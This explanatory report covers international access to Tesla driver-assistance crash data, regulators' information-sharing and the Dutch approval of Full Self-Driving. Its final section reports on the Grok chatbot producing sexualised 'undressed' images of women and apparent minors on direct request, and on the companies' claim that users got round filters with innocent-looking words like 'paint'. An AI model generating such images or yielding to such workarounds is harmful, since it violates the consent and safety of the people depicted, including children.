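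In that case a Tesla had run into the back of an Opel. The Tesla's driver said Autopilot was on and had failed to brake. Data from both cars showed that the Tesla had been travelling faster than the Opel, began braking 1.5 seconds after it and hit it at 38 km/h. The driver was the one who finally braked. According to Computable, a Dutch technology publication, NFI investigator Aart Spek concluded that the driver had reacted as quickly as could be expected and that the car had been following too closely for the traffic. Spek then asked whether the car or the driver was responsible for the following distance. Damen points out that the driver had chosen the settings, or at least switched them on.

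The logs sometimes point to a driver's mistake rather than a software fault. After a fatal Dutch crash, they showed that the driver had switched on only adaptive cruise control, which manages speed, and had not noticed that lane keeping was off. The driver looked away for too long and the Tesla drifted into the other lane. Without the logs, an investigator might have blamed Autopilot for failing to steer, or accepted Tesla's unsupported statement that Autopilot had not been steering, and in either case would not have explained the driver's mistake.

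The NFI's work also provided a check on the data Tesla supplied. In several criminal investigations, the Dutch authorities compared data obtained from Tesla's servers with the logs in the car and found no differences. This is good evidence that Tesla did not alter the data it supplied in those cases, though it does not show that the company always supplied everything relevant.

Damen reports that Hoogendijk's presentation also described a new practice in which the car uploaded its log files and then erased its own copy. A forensic investigator could still recover the erased files, but the only intact copy would be on a server. Damen noted that prosecutors already had to ask how they could lawfully obtain data from servers outside the EU.

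The NFI presented its results to the European association of accident investigators so that people in other countries could use them, and it released its decoding tools online. This is one of the few cases in which investigators in one country gave everyone else a way to examine a foreign manufacturer's product, and they didn't need a treaty or the manufacturer's consent to do it. South Korea's National Forensic Service has since studied the logs too, in *Tesla Log Data Analysis Approach from a Digital Forensics Perspective*.

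Investigators using this method need the car itself and must take apart at least some of the dashboard to reach the memory. The tools are also incomplete, and a maker can change its data format with an update, as Tesla did for the Model 3 in 2020 while the work was under way. The NFI did not know whether other manufacturers stored as much data, and it called for international rules requiring manufacturers to disclose what they record.

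### What European investigators can get now

In 2021, most authorities that investigated collisions in Europe had no routine access to data on driver assistance, according to ETSC. Their access has improved since, mainly because new cars must have readable event data recorders that include information about the assistance systems. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, also lets users of connected products, including car owners, obtain the data those products generate and pass them to others. Tesla's notice for owners and authorised recipients describes data in ordinary machine-readable formats. A driver who wants to prove that the software was at fault can therefore ask for the evidence, but a cyclist hit by the car cannot, because the cyclist was not its user.

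The Data Act is less useful to public authorities. They can use it to demand data from companies in exceptional circumstances, but not for investigating offences. In *Unlock Smart Cars Data*, ROADPOL, a network of European traffic police forces, asks the EU to change that restriction, in Article 16(2), to give the police access. ROADPOL, accident researchers and the vehicle inspection company DEKRA have made the same case to the president of the European Commission. The police can still get data through ordinary criminal procedure, by a seizure or a formal demand to the maker.

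Data from the event data recorder must not include or come with anything that would link them to a person, and the Commission interprets this as ruling out the time and place of the crash. ETSC argued that authorised investigators should have both, Global Highways reported, because a speed means little to researchers who do not know the road or its speed limit. The missing details are a minor nuisance for police at the scene, but a much more serious problem for anyone who wants to combine records from several countries to look for a pattern.

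According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), investigators may use the data for accident investigation and safety improvements but not for continuous monitoring. Ritsema van Eck and Vellinga note in a law journal article that the data could also be useful to prosecutors and to the parties in civil cases, and that they raise significant data protection concerns.

A Dutch investigator can now read the recorder of a new Tesla without asking the company, and can probably decode the logs of an older one with the NFI's tools. Much as in 2021, the investigator still has to ask Tesla for any data that exists only on its servers, and has to know what to ask for. The Netherlands is better placed than most countries to insist, because Tesla's European head office is in Amsterdam. The EU's faster orders for electronic evidence may not help, because the providers they cover may well not include carmakers.

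### Two cars that stopped on American freeways

At about 9:25 p.m. on 6 October 2025, a 2020 Tesla Model 3 was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida. A lorry tried to avoid it but clipped its rear and overturned, and the Tesla went off the road and hit a second lorry. The Tesla's driver, a 43-year-old man, died. FOX 35 Orlando's *1 dead after crash between 2 tractor trailers, Tesla on I-4* (2025) reported that the Florida Highway Patrol did not know why the car had stopped. News coverage at the time did not mention driver assistance.

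Just after 3 a.m. on 31 October, a Ford pickup struck the back of another 2020 Model 3, which was stationary on the Loop 202 freeway in Mesa, Arizona. The Tesla's driver died at the scene. Again, early reports did not mention driver assistance.

The electric-vehicle news site Electrek made the link to Tesla's software ten months later. Its article *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* matched the Florida crash to a report that Tesla had filed with NHTSA under the Standing General Order. The public version of the report leaves the city, vehicle, month and time visible. Tesla's time, converted to local time, was within minutes of the one the police had given. Lambert (2026), in *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*, matched the Arizona crash to a Tesla report in the same way. In both reports, Tesla had marked the driver assistance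 as "Verified Engaged", the car as "Stopped" and its speed as 0 mph.

In both, Tesla had also redacted all three fields that NHTSA's order lets a company keep confidential: the account of the crash, the software version, and whether the system was meant to operate on that road. As a result, the public file does not show whether the system was Autopilot or Full Self-Driving.

Electrek suspects "phantom braking", in which the software brakes for an obstacle that does not exist. It also acknowledges that the driver might have had a medical emergency while the system held the car in its lane, and says it does not know whether driver assistance caused the death. A medical emergency deserves more weight than the headlines give it, because many driver-assistance systems slow the car to a stop if the driver no longer responds. "Engaged" and "0 mph" could therefore describe either a fault or a safety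 feature working as intended. Two similar crashes within a month are a reason to investigate, but they do not establish whether driver assistance caused the death.

NHTSA receives the complete report without redactions, including the software version and the account of the crash, but it does not automatically receive the underlying data. Tesla states in its reports that it holds data from the event data recorder and from telematics, which NHTSA would have to request. The state police can read the recorder in the wreck if it survived, and can ask Tesla for the rest or get a court order. Electrek writes that nobody investigating the Arizona crash knew that driver assistance was on. That may be right, but Electrek had only just asked the Florida police whether Tesla had shared its data with them, and investigators can know things that the press never reports.

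A foreign authority sees only the public version unless NHTSA or Tesla chooses to tell it more. The RDW, the Dutch authority, approved Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in April 2026. It sealed its own safety review at Tesla's request, according to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026). From the public American file, the RDW could learn that two Teslas had stopped on freeways with some form of assistance on, but not which system was running or whether any car in Europe had the same version. Tesla had removed the account of what happened and the version number, which together would be enough to start a useful inquiry in Europe.

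### Why companies withhold data

Tesla redacts the account of the crash in 99.9% of its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact essentially none, according to Lambert (2026), *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. Lambert is a persistent critic of Tesla, but anyone can check this in NHTSA's public data. Tesla also files about 85% of all driver-assistance reports, which Lambert attributes partly to the number of miles its drivers cover with the system on. As a result, most of the industry's public reports of driver-assistance crashes are redacted.

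The legal ground for the redactions is commercial secrecy. A competitor might learn from a detailed account how Tesla's software handles a difficult situation, or work out from the version numbers which updates had gone wrong. The best counterargument is that other carmakers publish their accounts and stay in business, although they have far fewer crashes to report, so a rival has less to learn from them. Still, it's hard to see what a competitor would gain from reading that a car braked for a shadow, or from a software version, which is only a label.

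Tesla has also published crash data when it chose to. After the Model 3 hit the house in Katy, Texas, in 2026, the company did not respond to the media's requests for comment. But Ashok Elluswamy, its vice president of AI and software, wrote on X that the driver had manually overridden the system and that the car had been going 73 mph, according to Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026). His account may be accurate, but outsiders could not check it. If a company publishes only the data in its favour, the public gets a biased sample.

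Companies that develop automated vehicles have a more general reason for secrecy. Researchers at Cornell University and the University of Southern California interviewed 12 employees who work on safety at such companies. Their paper, *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), found two main barriers to sharing, as summarised by Kelley (2025) in *Why companies don't share AV crash data*. The first is that crash data reveal how a company builds and trains its machine-learning models. The second is that the employees regarded safety knowledge as private and as an advantage over competitors. This view makes commercial sense, because a company that has recorded a rare crash can train its software to avoid the next one, which a rival without the recording cannot do. The researchers described sharing as "political and fraught" even within companies.

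Twelve people are too few to represent an industry, and they were talking mainly about sharing information with other companies. Answering an investigator is different, because a regulator can keep confidential what a competitor would exploit. Kelley also writes that American and European rules require little more than the month, the manufacturer and whether anyone was hurt, but the American order requires considerably more.

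The researchers' remedies are still useful because they separate what others need to know from what the company wants to protect. A company could describe the accident without releasing the raw video. Universities could hold the data and answer questions about them without publishing the whole set. The company could also turn the crash into a test, for instance with pedestrians coming from one side and vehicles from the other, and regulators could require every automated vehicle to pass it. Countries could easily share such a test, since it contains no personal data and hardly any trade secrets. It would help prevent future crashes, but a bereaved family would not learn from it what happened in the original one.

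Privacy is the second reason. The NFI understood that Tesla encrypted its logs to protect both the technology and the drivers. The logs that the NFI decoded appeared to contain no GPS positions, but Jalopnik notes that someone could in theory use them to roughly reconstruct where a car had been. Video raises more difficulty because it may show passers-by who never agreed to be filmed.

Volker Orben of ROADPOL replies that an investigator needs only five seconds before a crash and 350 milliseconds after it, which would hardly amount to surveillance. That answer works for ordinary collisions but not for the cars in Florida and Arizona, which had already stopped when the other vehicles hit them. To find out why they stopped, an investigator might need several minutes of data and the video.

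Makers seldom give liability as a reason for withholding data, although it may be the strongest. Orben says that vehicle malfunctions are a common cause of crashes, so one should not expect manufacturers to help expose them, and wants an independent body to store the data. He probably overstates how often malfunctions are to blame, but makers have the same incentive not to expose them even if they are rare. One American lawsuit concerned a Model S on Autopilot that hit a parked truck, killing one person and injuring another. Tesla said that it could not find the crash data, so the plaintiffs' lawyers gave the hacker greentheonly a copy of the Autopilot computer's contents. Within minutes the hacker found key data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received it, according to the Washington Post, as quoted by FlowingData (2025). The case ended in a $243 million ruling against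 Tesla.

The episode may have been concealment or poor record-keeping, but the result is the same for an investigator abroad. The plaintiffs succeeded because they had the car's computer and access to an American court. A foreign authority with only a letter from the company saying the data could not be found would have had to close the case.

### When privacy and export rules stop a willing maker

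Sometimes a company is willing to cooperate but the law prevents it. Korean police wanted repair records from Tesla while investigating a complaint about its door handles. An official said it was difficult for Tesla to hand them over voluntarily because they contained personal information, so the police obtained a search warrant, Asia Business Daily reported. An investigator from another country would have needed mutual legal assistance to get the same records.

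European law has a similar effect. Suppose NHTSA asks a German carmaker for video of a crash in Munich, to compare it with crashes in Ohio. The video shows faces and number plates, which are personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Under Article 48, a foreign authority's order is not enough by itself to justify the transfer. The company needs an international agreement, such as a treaty on mutual legal assistance, or another legal ground. It may find one, but it risks a large fine if it is wrong, and waiting is usually much less risky.

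China's limits go further. In 2021, as the authorities paid closer attention to what car cameras and sensors collect, Tesla said it had set up a site in China to store this data, according to Claims Journal. Chinese rules on automotive data from the same year class some of it as "important data", including video from outside the car that shows faces or number plates. Companies must store important data in China and pass a government security assessment before sending it abroad. Under Article 36 of the Data Security Law, they also need official approval before giving a foreign court or law enforcement agency any data stored in China, including ordinary technical logs as well as personal data.

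In the Autopilot recalls, for example, Tesla could apply its American remedy in China within weeks because nothing prevented it from sending software into the country. When NHTSA later wanted to know whether the remedy worked, crashes of updated cars in China would have been useful evidence, but Tesla could not simply have sent their logs to the agency.

Investigators could avoid part of the problem by leaving the raw data where they are. A Chinese laboratory could read the logs of a crash and, with official approval, send abroad only the software version, the sequence of events and its conclusion. NHTSA would have to rely on an analysis it could not repeat, much as Dutch officials had to rely on Tesla in 2016.

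## What do vehicle regulators tell one another?

When a foreign manufacturer withholds crash data or its country's laws block access to it, an investigator can still ask another regulator what it knows. Vehicle regulators have exchanged information for decades, mainly about recalls and approvals. Their formal channels are fairly good at spreading news that a product has a problem, but few provide an explanation, and hardly any provide the logs a second country would need to check it.

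### Recalls in other countries

In August 1999 Ford began replacing Firestone tyres on its vehicles in Saudi Arabia because the treads were separating. American law did not require the company to tell NHTSA, which opened an investigation of the tyres nine months later. Congress then required manufacturers to report foreign recalls, and NHTSA wrote the detailed rule in 2002.

A vehicle maker must tell NHTSA within five working days of deciding on a safety recall or "other safety campaign" abroad, according to NHTSA's *Foreign Recalls and Campaigns*. This applies if the maker sells an identical or substantially similar vehicle in the United States. The deadline is the same when a foreign government makes the decision, and NHTSA said in 2002 that the maker must report even if that decision is not final.

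The Code of Federal Regulations' *Contents of reports* sets out what NHTSA receives. The maker must identify the vehicles, describe the defect and the remedy, name the countries, give the dates, and say whether it or a government made the decision. Unlike an American recall report, this report does not have to include a chronology of the complaints, repairs and crashes that led the maker to conclude there was a defect. NHTSA therefore learns what the maker thinks is wrong but not the evidence for it, though it can demand that evidence because the maker does business in the United States.

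The rule works better for tyres than for software. A maker runs a "safety campaign" when it writes to owners or dealers about using or repairing the vehicle safely, or tells dealers to stop selling it. A company that changes its driver-assistance software across Europe overnight without telling owners anything about safety could argue that it has nothing to report. Makers also do not have to report a foreign recall if they have already filed an equally broad American one for the same reason. Tesla therefore probably did not have to report its Chinese Autopilot recall, which came 24 days after the American one.

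Under a separate part of the same regulations, larger makers must list fatal incidents abroad that involve similar vehicles in their quarterly early-warning reports, if someone has made a claim against the company. NHTSA could learn of a death in France this way, even though the Standing General Order does not cover it. That might take months, and the entry would give little more than the vehicle, the date, the number of deaths and the parts allegedly at fault.

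All of this information goes to NHTSA. Other regulators can read its recall notices and many of its investigation documents online, but these American rules give them no right to anything it has not published.

### European alerts and the 1958 Agreement

The EU has two systems for warning about dangerous products. One of them, Safety Gate (formerly RAPEX), is for rapid alerts. When a national authority acts against a product that poses a serious risk, it notifies the European Commission, which passes the alert to the other countries and publishes a summary. For a car, the summary typically gives the model, the approval number and the build dates, and describes the defect in a sentence or two.

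The other system, ICSMS, is a database in which market surveillance authorities record their checks on products. They can attach test reports, so an authority that finds the cause of a problem can share it with other authorities by uploading its work. The public can see only part of the database.

Beyond the EU, regulators share information mainly through a United Nations treaty, the 1958 Agreement on vehicle regulations. Its parties include the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia, but not the United States, China or Canada. A party that applies a UN regulation accepts approvals that other parties have issued under it. If the Japanese authorities find, for example, that a car does not match its Dutch approval, they tell the Dutch authority, which must have the fault corrected and tell the other parties what it has done. A party can also ask another for the information behind its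 decision to grant, refuse or withdraw an approval.

That last right goes further than anything in the American rule because it can cover test results, but those results date from before the car went on sale. The Agreement has no equivalent procedure for crash logs, and it does not include NHTSA, which has the largest collection of driver-assistance crash reports.

### Reports on cars already in use

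UN Regulation 171 covers driver assistance and has been in force since September 2024. It requires makers to monitor how their systems perform on the road, notify the approval authority of serious events and report at least once a year. These reports should contain more information about causes than a recall notice does, because the maker has to analyse its own data. But they go to the authority that approved the system, and other countries depend largely on it to pass on important information.

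Similar duties are planned for automated driving systems. A UN working party approved draft global rules in January 2026, and the UN's vehicle forum was due to vote on them in June. UN regulations enter into force at least six months after the parties receive formal notice, so even if the forum approved the rules in June, they would not apply before about January 2027.

| Channel | Who tells whom | Trigger | Cause | Raw crash data |
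|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rule on foreign recalls | Maker tells NHTSA | Decision to hold a recall or safety campaign abroad | Description of the defect | No |
| EU Safety Gate | National authority tells the Commission, other countries and the public | Action against a dangerous product | A sentence or two | No |
| EU ICSMS | Market surveillance authorities tell one another | Check on a product | Test reports, if uploaded | Not routinely |
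| UN 1958 Agreement | Authorities tell one another | Faulty product, or a request about an approval | Nature of the fault; basis of the approval on request | No |
| UN Regulation 171 | Maker tells the authority that approved the system | Serious event, or regular report | Maker's own analysis | Not routinely |

### The Dutch approval of Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) has tested these arrangements in Europe. Tesla approached the Dutch authority, the RDW, in late 2024, and the RDW approved the system on 10 April 2026. The driver may take both hands off the wheel but must watch the road and be ready to take over.

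The approval combines two legal bases, because existing European rules allow hands-free assistance only on motorways and Tesla's system also works in cities. The RDW used Regulation 171 where it could. For the rest, it used Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation, an exception for technology that the rules do not yet cover, as heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* explains. An Article 39 approval is provisional and at first valid only in the country that grants it. Other member states may accept it for their own roads, and the Commission can extend it to the whole EU after a vote by a committee of member states.

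Article 39 also requires the authority to send the Commission and all the other member states a file that describes the tests and their results and shows that the new technology is at least as safe as the rules require. European regulators therefore have a right to see evidence about the system, but the procedure doesn't require anyone to make it public.

### A file the public cannot read

Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* describes emails between Tesla and the RDW that Reuters obtained through a public-records request. Tesla had pressed for confidentiality since late 2024. In April 2025, a Tesla employee wanted the RDW to confirm that it would "never" release a particular document, and wrote that Tesla could not provide more information "until this matter is clarified". The RDW replied that public-records law should not be a problem,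 because manufacturers can always ask for an exemption.

The RDW has since refused to publish its tests or explain how it judged them, saying it must protect information about manufacturers. It disputes that it did this for Tesla, and told Reuters that it makes its own decisions about trade secrets. That is consistent with the emails, which show what Tesla asked for but not why the RDW agreed. Regulators in six other countries, including Germany, Norway and Denmark, also declined to release data on the system because of trade secrets.

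Commercial secrecy is a better reason for withholding approval files than for redacting Tesla's crash reports, because the files may include designs that would help a rival, and Tesla's email shows how quickly a company can stop supplying such details. But the RDW has not explained how its test results could reveal commercial secrets. Oliver Carsten, a professor at the University of Leeds who has helped to draft European rules on automated driving, told Reuters he saw no reason why such details "couldn't be public".

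Tesla itself weakened the case for secrecy on 1 September 2026 by publishing a safety dashboard that it had shared with European regulators in April. The company called the dashboard "one of the key pieces of evidence" behind the Dutch approval, according to Reuters' *Tesla touts European supervised self-driving safety data ahead of EU vote*. Tesla evidently did not think that part of the evidence was too sensitive to release once it wanted public support.

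Regulators shared data with one another that they kept confidential from the public. The Norwegian road authority reviewed data from the RDW and found that it differed from the statistics on Tesla's website. In emails that Reuters saw, the authority told Norwegian drivers that Tesla's published figures made the cars look safer than the data the regulators had. Regulators ought to share data in this way, but the drivers could not check the authority's claim because the data was confidential.

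### The American statistics

*Tesla presented misleading 'Full Self-Driving' safety data to European regulators*, by Kirkham and Mannes (Reuters, June 2026), describes Tesla's correspondence with the Dutch and Swedish authorities. In a November 2024 letter to the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, Tesla linked to its safety report and claimed that more use of Full Self-Driving "leads to safer roads". The figures on Tesla's website were mostly American. Shortly after the Dutch approval, a Tesla policy manager asked the Swedish authorities for a similar one and attached slides. According to the slides, Teslas using the system travelled more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver, and the technology could have saved 32,000 lives.

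Researchers told Reuters that the comparison was unsound. Tesla counted its own crashes only if an air bag opened, but compared them with an American rate that included much milder crashes. It also compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older and lacks many newer safety features. The estimate of lives saved assumed that Teslas running the software would replace every vehicle in the country, including lorries and motorcycles, and that each would be at least seven times safer than the vehicle it replaced. Ten of the 11 researchers Reuters consulted called the data misleading marketing, according to *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026).

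The RDW replied that it "does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics", but did not say whether it had assessed the American figures. It gave more detail in *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after the story. It had carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own, on tracks and public roads, over more than 3,000 hours. It had also compared data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system to data from recent Teslas without it. The RDW's data experts checked how Tesla had collected the data and reviewed its statistical analysis.

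The reply answers the charge that the RDW approved the system because of the American statistics. It also confirms that the RDW used Tesla's European data, and NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026) reported that the authority had relied on them in part. This is not improper, since only the maker can collect data from so many cars. But to judge the approval, an outsider needs to see the European data and the RDW's checks.

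Vincent Karremans, the Dutch infrastructure minister, defended the approval in parliament on 16 June. The transcript, Tweede Kamer's *Vragen De Hoop*, shows that he accepted that Tesla's figures could be questioned and said his own officials had told him so. He said those officials had played no part in the RDW's decision. The opposition MP Habtamu de Hoop asked whether anyone had independently verified the RDW's research. Karremans said yes, because the RDW had done the research independently. That means Tesla did not do the research, but it does not answer whether anyone had checked the RDW's work. The minister refused to pause the approval or consult ETSC, the road-safety group, saying he did not want to make the process political. He agreed only to look at what he could share with parliament.

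Karremans and the RDW also pointed out that nearly 40,000 Teslas had by then driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with the system, without any relevant incidents. That is reassuring about frequent, obvious failures, but it is very little evidence about deaths. Dutch traffic as a whole covers roughly 200 million kilometres for each person killed, so a system no safer than the average driver would most likely also have driven that far without a death.

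Tesla had more data by September. It reported 12 collisions with the system on in the five countries that then allowed it, against 627 in manually driven Teslas, and calculated that the system had 4.1 times fewer collisions. These are at least European figures for the European software. But 12 is a small number. Chance could easily have made it seven or 20, which would change the 4.1 to about seven or two and a half. Drivers also choose when to use the system. If they prefer to drive manually in car parks, roadworks or snow, the manual figure will look worse for reasons unrelated to the software.

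### How hard did the RDW look?

In October 2026 Reuters published a longer investigation based on hundreds of pages of emails with regulators in seven countries. *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), the version carried by Claims Journal, reports that Tesla repeatedly tried to make the Dutch review less intensive and had some success in setting the terms and methods of the tests. Tesla also objected to a bill of €365,000, according to *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026). RDW staff often wrote back about "shared" or "mutual" objectives, and five experts on automated-vehicle regulation told Reuters that this tone made them doubt the RDW's impartiality.

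The RDW did not comment on the emails, but said that it assesses all manufacturers' systems "objectively and independently" and that contact with a manufacturer is a routine part of an assessment. Some contact is unavoidable over 18 months of testing, and friendly emails are weak evidence of a lenient test. Tesla's influence over the methods would matter more, but outsiders can't tell how much it mattered because the methods are in the sealed file. The EU system adds to the concern because a manufacturer can choose which country's authority to apply to, and an authority with a reputation for being difficult may get less work.

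Seven traffic-safety researchers also examined the European research that Tesla had sent to regulators. The research compared Tesla's professional drivers, who used the system, with ordinary owners who drove manually. The professionals had driven too few miles to calculate a crash rate, so Tesla counted substitutes for crashes, such as hard braking, sharp cornering, honking and infrequent use of turn signals. The researchers thought hard braking was a reasonable though imperfect sign of danger, and honking a poor one. All seven concluded that the study gave no evidence for Tesla's main claim, that the system prevents fatal crashes.

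### Other countries and the Dutch tests

Lithuania was the first to accept the Dutch approval, and Estonia followed on 29 May. Belgium and Denmark joined on 10 June and Slovenia in September. Prior (2026) counted 12 of the EU's 27 member states in favour by late November, after Italy's endorsement.

Most of these countries seem to have done little testing. Slovenia recognised the Dutch approval rather than testing the system, according to The Next Web's *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla's FSD*. ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* reports that Flanders, the Belgian region that handled the matter, had authorised about 5,000 kilometres of tests. Popa (2026) therefore goes too far in writing, in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, that none of the first five countries to follow the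 Netherlands tested anything themselves. The distance authorised in Flanders is still less than a third of one per cent of the distance in the Dutch file.

The European system exists so that countries can rely on one another's work, which is usually sensible. The RDW issues about 50,000 type approvals a year, and it would be a waste for Estonia to repeat them. But if the RDW missed something, every country that relied on it has missed it too. In this case, FDM, an association of Danish motorists, assessed the system for itself and reported a serious error in how it behaved, and a Belgian safety group found that the system often misreads speed limits.

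Some authorities have reached their own view of Tesla's supervised self-driving system. In a letter of 30 April, the Swedish Transport Administration opposed EU approval unless Tesla removes the system's ability to ignore speed limits, according to Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026). France's transport minister said in July that the country would not approve the system in its current form because of speeding and inadequate checks on the driver's attention. The Finnish agency observed that the system often makes safer decisions than a human, but doubted whether drivers could retake control in time if it suddenly made a mistake.

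The American statistics could still have had an effect in Greece. In May a Greek regulator supported approval by citing data "from the other side of the Atlantic" that showed a very significant drop in accidents. The transport ministry declined to tell Reuters whether the data came from Tesla's safety report. If they did, the figures that the RDW says it ignored helped persuade a government that was planning to accept the RDW's approval.

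### Did European regulators see the American crash files?

When the Dutch authority, the RDW, approved the system, NHTSA had two open investigations of the American version. One concerned traffic violations such as running red lights, and the other whether the car warns the driver when glare or dirt degrades its cameras. On 16 April, ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) asked the RDW whether it had known of the investigations and, if so, how it had dealt with the concerns in the European version.

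The RDW does not appear to have published an answer. It did not mention American crash files in its two public explanations of the approval, and neither did Karremans. When De Hoop raised 67 American deaths involving Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, the minister replied by citing the Dutch mileage. The public record does not show whether the RDW or any other European authority obtained files from an American crash investigation, or asked for them. They may have done so in confidence, but none of the formal channels would have brought them the files automatically, because NHTSA is outside the 1958 Agreement and an open investigation is not a recall.

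The RDW says the American and European versions use different software and are not comparable. If that is right, neither American crashes nor Tesla's American safety record is much evidence about the safety of the European version. The RDW is consistent on this, since it says it did not use the American statistics. Its argument would be stronger if it had shown which parts of the software differ, because two versions can have different limits on speed or steering and still share the part that mistakes a shadow for an obstacle.

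For example, the RDW could have asked NHTSA which software versions were running in the two Teslas that stopped on American freeways in October 2025, and then asked Tesla whether the same code was running in Europe. NHTSA might have declined to share the redacted version numbers, but Tesla needed the RDW's approval and would have had little reason to refuse.

American safety investigations are easier to use because the NTSB publishes its reports. On 31 March, ten days before the Dutch approval, the agency linked drivers' overreliance on driver assistance to two fatal crashes. On 24 June it began investigating the crash in Katy, Texas, where a Tesla hit a house. If the NTSB finds a fault in the software, European regulators will be able to read about it when the public can, possibly a year or more after the crash.

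### A crash in Antwerp

Suppose a Tesla using the system stops without warning on a motorway near Antwerp, and a lorry hits it. The Belgian police investigate. Tesla has to report to the RDW, which for now requires monthly rather than annual reports on the system. The RDW can then demand more data, investigate further or impose measures on Tesla.

At a meeting of an EU working group on 1 July, a Swiss representative asked whether the RDW would analyse the in-service reports for countries that adopt its approval. The RDW answered that if a situation arose in such a country, it would contact the authorities there to discuss it, according to ETSC (2026). So Belgium would hear from the RDW, although its police would already know about the crash. The RDW did not say that it would tell Denmark or Italy, where the same software would be running. ETSC considers it unclear whether other countries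 would be alerted, who would lead a technical investigation, and how the findings would be shared.

If the RDW concluded that the system posed a serious risk, EU law would require it to act and to inform the other member states. That leaves a gap in the weeks or months before the RDW reaches that conclusion, when a Danish official who knew about the Belgian case might recognise a similar one. The RDW could fill most of this gap by sending a short notice, with the software version and a description of the event, to every country that has accepted the approval. It could do so under current law, provided that Tesla's commercial secrets stayed within the authorities.

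Tesla would have to tell NHTSA within five working days of deciding on a European recall, or in a quarterly report if someone had died and the family had made a claim. If Tesla corrected the fault with an ordinary software update, NHTSA might never learn about the crash from an official source, even though Tesla develops the software in the United States.

### The EU vote

As of early December 2026, the member states had not voted on EU-wide approval of Tesla's assisted-driving system. Tesla had said a vote could take place on 6 October, but the committee set aside only 25 minutes that day for further discussion (Loupia, 2026, *Tesla repousse encore l'arrivée de son FSD dans l'Union européenne*). The next meeting was moved from 1 December to 7 December and then to 15 December (Faisal, 2026, *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*). The draft agenda for that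 meeting is the first to mention a possible formal vote.

EU-wide approval needs votes from at least 15 member states with at least 65% of the EU's population. The 12 countries that have accepted the system nationally will probably vote for it, but they don't have to. The Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make safety-related changes before EU-wide approval, according to *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026). The RDW has already approved some changes, including a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving, which does not suggest that the car drives itself. If the Commission refuses the authorisation, the provisional approvals lapse after six months.

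A vote in favour would also affect countries outside the EU. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* points out that Article 40 of the same regulation would require the Commission to start adapting the rules to the new technology, in this case by proposing amendments to UN Regulation 171. Japan, Britain and other parties to the 1958 Agreement would then have to decide whether to support those amendments. Unlike the EU's member states, they have no right under Article 39 to see the Dutch file.

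## What happens when many countries investigate the same chatbot or image generator?

Vehicle regulators have a treaty and agreed procedures for recalls, but authorities had nothing comparable for chatbots when Grok began altering photographs to undress the people in them at the end of 2025. Over the next year, more than a dozen authorities acted, each under whatever law it had, and several asked the same two companies similar questions.

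The companies are X and xAI, which develops Grok. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, took over their shared parent company in February 2026. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) describes three ways to use Grok. Anyone on X can tag the @Grok account, which replies in public. Users can also chat with Grok privately inside X, or use Grok's separate app and website. On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures of other people. Within days, people were using Grok to show women and children in revealing clothes and sexual poses.

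X and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that "adversarial users" had got round their safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "paint" or "floss". But AI Forensics, a non-profit that studies online platforms, found in *Grok Unleashed Updated* (2026) that users did not need such workarounds, because Grok complied with simple, direct requests.

### How many images?

The figure quoted most often is about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. According to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), it comes from Genevieve Oh, a researcher on social media and deepfakes, who analysed the images that the @Grok account posted to X over 24 hours. Gomez and colleagues mistakenly credit it to AI Forensics. The analysis ran from 5 to 6 January, and the other five leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour, according to The Star's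 *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026).

AI Forensics collected about 20,000 images that @Grok had generated between 25 December and 1 January. It reports in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) that 53% showed people in minimal attire, and that 2% showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, as judged by Google's Gemini model. These percentages are shares of the images collected and don't measure the rate at which @Grok produced such images.

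Two other estimates are higher than Oh's. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made and classed 65% as sexualised. That works out at about 3 million images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Over the 11 days CCDH studied, this averages more than 11,000 an hour. The New York Times (2026) ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the picture was sexual. Its estimate of 1.8 million sexual images in nine days averages about 8,300 an hour. So 6,700 an hour was probably not the peak, although people often call it that.

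The estimates differ partly because each group defined "sexualised" differently. None could check whether the person in the picture had consented, and all counted only what Grok posted publicly on X.

X and xAI gave the Canadian commissioner very few numbers, though they could have supplied better ones. X said that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. xAI said it had no reliable way to count the harmful images made in Grok's own app and on its website.

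### What the authorities did

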